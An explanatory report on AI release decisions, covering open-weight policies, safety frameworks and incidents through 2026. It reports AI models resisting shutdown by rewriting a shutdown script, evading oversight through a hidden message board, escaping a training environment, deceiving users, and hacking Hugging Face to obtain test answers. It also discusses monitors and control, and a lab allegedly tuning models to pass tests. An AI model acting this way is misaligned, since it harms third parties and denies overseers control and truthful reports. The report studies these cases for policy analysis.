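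Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) explained that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Amazon also rents out computers, so it can earn money when people run a free model on them. Amazon promises in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* not to deploy models above certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. That promise is harder to keep with open weights, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

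The leading Chinese developers of open models include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that sharing it earns a company respect and helps attract talented people. In 2025 DeepSeek published safety results for R1 and rated the model only moderately safe without the additional filters used on its own service.

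DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve hosted access and open weights separately. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model without the filters that run on its servers, because people who download the model don't get those filters. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

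In a test by Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. The test was for loss of control, but filters can hide dangerous behaviour in misuse tests in the same way.

DeepSeek assigns each model a level in each of the four areas:

| Level | How the model compares | Condition for publishing weights |
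|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the strongest open-weight model, but behind leading closed models | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or better than leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

It makes sense to rate each area separately, because a model can be much stronger in some areas than in others. In Amazon's comparison, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one coding test (77.9 to 71.2) but much lower on a science test (35.7 to 67.9).

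The ethics committee has at least seven members. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that they come from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when needed. DeepSeek promises to keep its safety evaluators separate from the teams that manage releases, but the committee that approves a release can include people with an interest in launching it. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis for L3 models. This will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has followed its own rules.

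The Chinese government may also restrict releases. In July, Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported that analysts had warned of tighter regulation as Chinese models approached the frontier. By October, Beijing had proposed new export controls. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted these as a sign that China could stop the flow of open models, though it was not doing so yet.

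### Marginal risk as models improve

DeepSeek's levels use the marginal risk argument as a rule for releasing models. If a stronger model is already available to download, the company treats a weaker one as adding little danger. The argument was a persuasive defence of early open models, which often gave criminals little more help than a search engine did.

The argument weakens as open models approach the best closed ones. On Amazon's private software engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5 at 55.3, though well behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 85.3. An open model less capable than Opus 5.5 may still help criminals more, because Anthropic can refuse their requests and close their accounts. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that overriding an open model's safeguards takes little expertise or money.

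Defences may also fail to keep up with attacks. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* supports a strong presumption in favour of openness, partly because open models have helped alignment research, but predicts that attackers will gain a large advantage in the long run. It argues that even if people can protect infrastructure, human bodies will remain vulnerable to new weapons. It describes terrorists as a smaller concern than a state such as North Korea acquiring the ability to kill billions.

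Defenders of open weights reply that people should measure the danger before restricting anything. Lambert accepts that open models may eventually cross a moral threshold in cybersecurity, and thinks open image generators have already crossed one because of nonconsensual deepfakes. He wants comparable tests of open and closed models, an assessment of how vulnerable infrastructure is, and evidence of how much organisations can fix while they have private access to a model. The programmer antirez argues that open weights pose the mildest of the AI risks, because the first serious incident will probably happen inside a frontier company while it tests a new model.

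Antirez's argument is mainly about loss of control and accidents, so it does little to address worries about fraud or weapons. Lambert's is more useful. If closed models find software flaws several months before open ones can, defenders may have time to fix many of them, though developing a vaccine against a new pathogen usually takes longer.

DeepSeek's baseline also moves with each new release. If one careless developer publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model may fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, and the ethics committee would no longer have to approve it.

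### Greenblatt on biological weapons

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, expects some open-weight releases to kill many people but thinks their benefits probably outweigh the harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had this ability.

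Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He puts the deaths from COVID at around 30 million and thinks open models would raise the annual chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% increase would give 30,000 expected deaths, so his total also depends on a higher probability or worse pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which he thinks exceeds the ordinary economic benefits.

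Greenblatt weighs this against the benefit of a lower risk of AI takeover. With open weights, researchers outside the companies can retrain a model, remove its refusals and examine its internal workings, which may help them learn to control later systems. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity.

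The result depends largely on those figures. Twenty percent of about 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths from takeover, so reducing that number by one part in 16,000 would save as many people as a year of open release would kill. Someone who thinks the expected toll from takeover is a thousand times smaller would need a reduction of about one part in 16, which is much harder to believe. Two people who agree about the risk of bioterrorism could therefore disagree about release because they estimate the risk of takeover differently.

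Greenblatt's practical advice is more cautious than this calculation suggests. He doesn't campaign for such releases, which he says would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he would consider it unilateral and aggressive for a company to make one. But he thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. He wants companies to keep their promises, test for biological risks, remove virology data from training and support stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

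There is some evidence that removing dangerous training data helps. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model resisted extensive attempts to retrain it on that material, but it could still use dangerous information in a user's prompt. Greenblatt guesses that such measures might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three.

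One commenter disputed the benefits Greenblatt claimed, saying that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some larger models and would probably use more, but agreed that the effect was uncertain. He also accepted that open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Another commenter worried that states unable to build a frontier model could adapt an open one.

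The argument applies only up to a certain level of ability. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He wrote in June 2025, and whether his conclusion applies to the open models of late 2026 depends on whether they have reached that level.

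### The unilateralist's curse

Greenblatt's word "unilateral" refers to a problem that arises whenever several developers can each make the same release. Even if they all want to do good, the most optimistic one makes the decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

In their model, each developer estimates a release's value to society, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the release is harmful, and *p* is the chance that one developer's error is large enough to make it look worthwhile. All *N* developers hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With ten developers who each have a 10% chance of misjudging the release, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

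| Chance that each developer is wrong | 1 developer | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The 65% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 10%. If five relied on one test and five on another, the chance would be 19%. Real developers use many of the same benchmarks and read the same papers, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent.

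The result also fails if developers consider one another's judgment. If the ten voted and followed the majority, a harmful release would require at least six of them to be wrong, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases. Bostrom and colleagues show that developers who can't communicate can still reduce the problem by demanding stronger evidence of benefit before acting, and that the evidence they demand should be stronger when there are more developers.

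A further condition is that a single release does all the damage, no matter who makes it. This does not hold if one developer would filter the training data and another wouldn't, because they are considering different releases. If the release is beneficial, having many independent developers helps, because any one of them can release the model even if the others are mistakenly cautious.

The formula also assumes that developers have good intentions. If a company releases a harmful model to gain customers, rather than because it misjudged the harm, a better estimate of the harm may not stop it. The probability of release could then be much higher than the formula gives.

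Something like the unilateralist's curse happened with Stable Diffusion in October 2022. Stability AI had delayed version 1.5, and one of its executives said regulators and the public wanted more attention to safety. Runway, which had helped develop the model, published the weights anyway. Stability asked Hugging Face to take them down but soon withdrew the request. One partner can thus release a model despite another's caution, though the case doesn't prove that Runway was wrong to publish.

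Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice to conform. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg probably wouldn't have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had needed the consent of colleagues who also had access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that society may once have been so hostile to independent action that the curse helped offset that hostility. Their argument seems to fit open weights better than most scientific disputes, because developers can't recall published weights the way scientists can refute a published theory.

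### Open-weight developers that held back

Meta withheld some models even while it promoted openness. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but kept the model and code private because of possible misuse. A month later it published three sizes of Llama 2 but held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had enough time to test that model for harmful behaviour.

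In March 2025, OpenAI announced plans for its first large language model with published weights since GPT-2. It postponed the release in June, then again in July to run more safety tests. Altman explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were published. It released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

OpenAI had removed some dangerous chemical and biological material from the training data. It then trained the larger model, as a well-funded attacker might, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even after this, the model did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework classes as high risk, and it performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. Outside experts reviewed the method. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary test of refusals because it measures what the model can do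 without its safeguards, although an attacker with better techniques might achieve more.

OpenAI also compared the altered model with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but would not advance it substantially. Earlier Chinese releases thus helped make OpenAI's release look acceptable.

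## What closed companies did when they foresaw harm

A company that keeps a model on its own servers has more ways to act on a concern than OpenAI had when it published gpt-oss. Its choices show how much it will give up to prevent a harm it expects. The public record of these choices is lopsided because it consists mostly of launches that went badly and delays that companies chose to announce. It doesn't include the risky features that product managers quietly dropped.

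### From a test result to a release decision

A safety framework is a company's written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. It is meant to settle how the company will respond to a bad test result before there is pressure to meet a launch date. In its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, OpenAI names a few kinds of severe harm, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describes the abilities that would make each much more likely. Staff test new models for those abilities. A model that reaches the High level needs strong enough safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage even before release.

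OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. One is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The other is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many", and a model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor tools. Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough is even harder, because the panel that advises OpenAI's leadership can't rely on a score. But a framework does help an engineer who is worried about one of the listed harms, because colleagues can't easily dismiss the concern as out of scope.

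Much of this is voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It said the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current law (OpenAI, 2026). The company can presumably rewrite those parts at any time.

### GPT-4o and Grok

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was an early trial of the framework. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. Some employees objected that the company had failed at its own process. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

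The text and image features went to all users, including free users. In its system card, a safety document published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model low on three of the framework's four risks and borderline medium on persuasion, which was within the limit for release. OpenAI took longer to release the new voice feature. In tests, the model had occasionally imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI restricted it to preset voices and added a detector for any other voice.

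OpenAI set GPT-4o's release date before it had the safety ratings, so the fact that they were acceptable doesn't justify the rush. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging among other things that it had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility. The framework did not cover that kind of harm, so a longer round of the same tests might also have missed it.

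The case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is worse because the specific harm was already familiar. xAI's usage rules banned pornographic depictions of real people. In August 2025 consumer groups asked US regulators to investigate after a "spicy" setting in its video generator produced topless clips of a celebrity. Staff reportedly gave warnings too. Yet in late December xAI made it easy for users of X, the social network it owns, to have Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

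The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters still obtained some sexualised images in later tests.

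This harm came entirely from misuse. Because xAI hosted the tool, it was able to restrict the feature within weeks, but it could have done so before launch. xAI's risk framework concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company could follow such a policy fully and still release a tool for digitally undressing strangers.

### Selected partners first

In April 2026, Anthropic foresaw that criminals could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It said it had no plans for general release.

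Defenders of open models thought the warnings were exaggerated. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his talk of danger, though another investor called the warnings credible. Anthropic later released Mythos 5, withdrew it in June under the government directive, and then restored access, starting with cyber defenders. In September the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

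Restricting a model to chosen customers is a sensible precaution against misuse, since a bank's security team, for example, is unlikely to use it for crime. It does less to control what the model itself does. Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, about as trustworthy a user as a company could pick, documented 19 unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Mythos 5, including attempts to create fake online identities.

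### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test's answers. The company had run them without some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure their full ability. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

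OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one internal team saw the first warning signs in late May, when an agent (a model working through a task on its own) used an improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much it mattered, according to OpenAI.

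This resembles how concerns get lost in ordinary firms. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it didn't use them in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, inside OpenAI. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The account of what staff missed in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

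### The Astra pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, its next major model, which had played no part in the breach. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

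Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no sum. It estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched.

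Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had published a 186-page report days earlier and said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary for its own models.

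By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, its first model to get that rating, and had decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that worries about misuse and loss of control drove the delay, and OpenAI tested for both.

In tests that used trick requests to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and this figure leaves out OpenAI's filters and account checks, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs those safeguards.

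To test for loss of control, OpenAI simulated the situation that had led to the breach, including tempting systems that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation around a failure it already knew about and was training its models to avoid.

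OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with paying subscribers and software developers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Because it restricted those abilities and not the whole model, it could still sell Astra widely.

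OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first warning. The framework changed how OpenAI trained and released the model, and the company spent money and time it would probably have preferred to keep. But Axios reported at the time of the pause that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, so the case shows that the company was willing to wait for safeguards and is much weaker evidence that a Critical rating could lead it to give up a model.

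### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. These are problems with controlling the model, and OpenAI's explanation did not mention misuse.

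OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in its own tests, and the public never got the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. People are least likely to catch deception by an agent they leave to work alone, so the model's main selling point made its faults more serious.

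OpenAI's customers still had new products after the cancellation, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month. But the timing was awkward, since the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the story hours before OpenAI confirmed it, so nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI would have announced the decision itself.

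OpenAI was also under pressure from another failure. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and the company paused training again (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. The proposal would require a decision earlier than a framework built around release does, because a model can do damage while it is still in training.

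### The dispute over the preparedness team

A framework also depends on the people who run the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the breach, and described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders responsible for each kind of risk all reported to Jain.

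Constantin (2026) gives both versions in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for TNW, and admits that the site should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that responsibilities moved to existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

People still dispute whether a team exists in more than name. TNW originally complained that no single group now had the whole picture. Having everyone report to Jain may solve this, if Jain has the time and authority to combine their findings. Specialists who sit with the researchers may also learn about a problem sooner, which would have helped in May, but they may find it harder to delay a launch that their own colleagues are working towards. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the change, so the new arrangement evidently didn't prevent the company from abandoning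 a launch. But OpenAI cancelled that model because of how the model itself behaved, and the public has yet to see the same people block one because of what criminals might do with it.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment. In a 2023 essay on planning for AGI, Sam Altman argued that people and institutions adapt better to a series of smaller steps than to one sudden leap. OpenAI also said that year that developers cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a model, however much laboratory work they do. On this view, a company that waits for complete knowledge will never have it, and will eventually release a much more powerful system into a world with no practice in handling it.

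Cybersecurity has given the companies another reason to release, because defenders can fix the flaws they find first. OpenAI makes this argument repeatedly in its announcements about Astra, and Anthropic relied on it when choosing partners for Mythos. A company can also start with strict filters and relax them later. OpenAI expected Astra's filters to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intends, and planned to adjust them as it learned.

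The argument for iterative deployment works best when the company can see a harm quickly and the victims can recover from it. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice fits fairly well. Grok's image editor did not, since the women pictured could not get the images back, and xAI could have foreseen most of what it learned. For biological weapons the approach would be reckless, because the company might not learn of a harm until there was an outbreak. Companies that defend iterative deployment mostly accept this, which is why their frameworks require safeguards before release for the most severe harms.

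A company also learns from real use only about what it monitors. Internal use is also iterative deployment, with staff in place of customers. Before the breach, OpenAI received the feedback it needed but didn't act on it. In one respect, OpenAI's customers were better protected than Hugging Face. In later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary setup and instructions.

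### If a rival will release anyway

Companies also argue that holding a model back achieves little when a competitor will soon release a similar one. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true for each company and still leave everyone worse off.

Suppose two companies have built similar models. If only one releases its model, it earns 10 and the other loses 3. If both release, they share the customers and earn 4 each. If neither releases, each gets 0. The first release harms society by 20. The second adds only 3, because most people who want to misuse such a model already have one. Each company that releases bears 2 of the harm, for instance through lawsuits.

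| One company's result | Its rival releases | Its rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It releases | 4 − 2 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| It holds back | −3 | 0 |

Releasing is better in both columns, so each company releases regardless of what it expects the other to do. Together they earn 8 and society suffers 23 of harm, for a total of −15, compared with 0 if both had held back. (The 23 already includes the 2 that each company bears.) Each company can correctly say that its own release added only 3 to the harm because the other was releasing anyway. Both can use this marginal risk argument to excuse the remaining 20 of harm.

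The outcome changes if releasers bear more of the harm. Call the amount each one bears *b*. If the rival holds back, releasing brings 10 − *b* and holding back brings 0, so holding back is better once *b* is above 10. If the rival releases, releasing brings 4 − *b* and holding back brings −3, so holding back is better once *b* is above 7. Holding back is therefore the best choice in both cases when *b* is above 10. When *b* is between 7 and 10, each company wants to do the opposite of the other, and probably one of them releases. A rule that made releasers pay for all the harm in equal shares would be enough to make both hold back, since a lone releaser would owe 20 and two would owe 11.5 each.

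Real companies have more choices than the example allows. They can release a system to only a few partners. They also face similar decisions every few months, so one can hold back on condition that the other does too. And they know far less about the harm than the example assumes. Still, the example's reasoning appears in their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development when a model reached certain capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

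Shared rules would remove much of that excuse. OpenAI promises in *AI policy window* to work with other frontier companies on voluntary standards and push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Its pause in August is some evidence against the bleakest reading of the example, since it held back parts of its training while Anthropic saw no need to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the simple version of the example leaves out a disadvantage of continuing.

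The breach had also raised *b*. The models had broken into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. An agent that deceives its user is also a poor product. With Grok, most of the initial harm fell on women and children who had never agreed to be in the pictures, and xAI restricted the feature only after governments and regulators had begun to impose consequences for it. These cases are few, and the companies differ in many other ways, but the cases fit the example's prediction that a company will hold back more readily when much of the harm would fall on the company itself. That is more often true of loss of control than of misuse.

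## What current and former staff say

A company chooses which reasons to give when it announces a release. Current and former staff can describe the arguments beforehand, including those that cautious colleagues lost. But most of them saw only one part of the company, and many own shares in it or left unhappy. Most of the public testimony comes from people who have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

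### Warnings in 2024

Gladstone AI, a company that studied AI risks for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts for a report published in March 2024, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Perrigo (2024) describes what some of them said in private. One described what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" that came from their lab's wish not to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain an AGI, although the lab expected that someone might build one soon. A person with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was adjusting its models to pass safety tests, which would undermine any policy that ties release to test results. The four companies did not immediately respond to Time magazine.

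Gladstone named neither the speakers nor their employers, so no company could respond to a specific accusation. Readers also can't tell whether the complaints came from four labs or one.

Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, criticized the company under his own name. He had co-led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes Leike's complaints that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, then responded that they were willing to delay releases that did not meet their safety bar. Lawfare concluded that the company no longer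 took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than Leike's evidence, since a company can take a risk seriously and still give the people working on it less than it promised.

Leike may have risked a lot of money by explaining why he left. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that a former employee who said anything about their reasons for leaving was probably giving up millions of dollars.

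In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter, "A Right to Warn", that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. OpenAI had already said it was removing some of the harsher terms, after the news site Vox revealed them. In response to the letter, it said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it set up an anonymous hotline.

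Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details and not connecting their worries to actual products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, made one specific allegation. He told the *New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but later acknowledged a small test with an early version of the model. Outsiders need this kind of detail because a company can confirm or refute it, but it is also the riskiest kind for an employee under strict confidentiality terms to give.

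### Two emails about testing

In late September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* described emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The two worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to Business Standard's version of the story, the employees said that no extra security followed. They asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to speak.

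OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He also accepted that the company needed to improve faster (Yang, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

The emails are better evidence than most insider testimony because the employees wrote them before the breach, so hindsight can't have shaped the warning, though it may have shaped which warning became news. If staff raised fifty worries that spring and forty-nine came to nothing, the executives would look less negligent for missing one. But a release date would have been a poor answer to any of them, because it doesn't address whether the worry was correct.

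The emails are consistent with OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not know about the agents' message board, because executives could have known that monitoring was limited without knowing what it had failed to detect.

In this case, the concern reached the company's top leaders, who kept to the launch schedule anyway. In many ordinary companies, an engineer's concern never reaches the launch meeting.

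Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been warning leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many unrelated projects, and some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

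Weak security can lead to misuse, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the company's filters. But the five sources described access to code and documents, and OpenAI said its main code store did not contain the weights.

### Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had led the safety team's transparency work and the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr.

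Robinson thinks iterative deployment amounts to trial and error. OpenAI looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In his view, the failures get bigger as the models become more capable, until a single failure does more damage than the company can justify by what it learns.

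The safety staffer who quit OpenAI blames its pace, saying the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He does not blame his former colleagues, whom he calls smart and hard-working. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage them.

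As an alternative, Robinson points to nuclear power and aviation. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as wanting releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous action gets past any one safeguard one time in 20. Three safeguards that fail independently would all miss it only one time in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But if a single wrong setting can switch off all three, the chance that they all miss it is at least the chance of that wrong setting. Adding safeguards therefore helps much less than the multiplication suggests unless somebody has also looked for errors that would defeat them all at once, and a company with a launch date may not have time to look.

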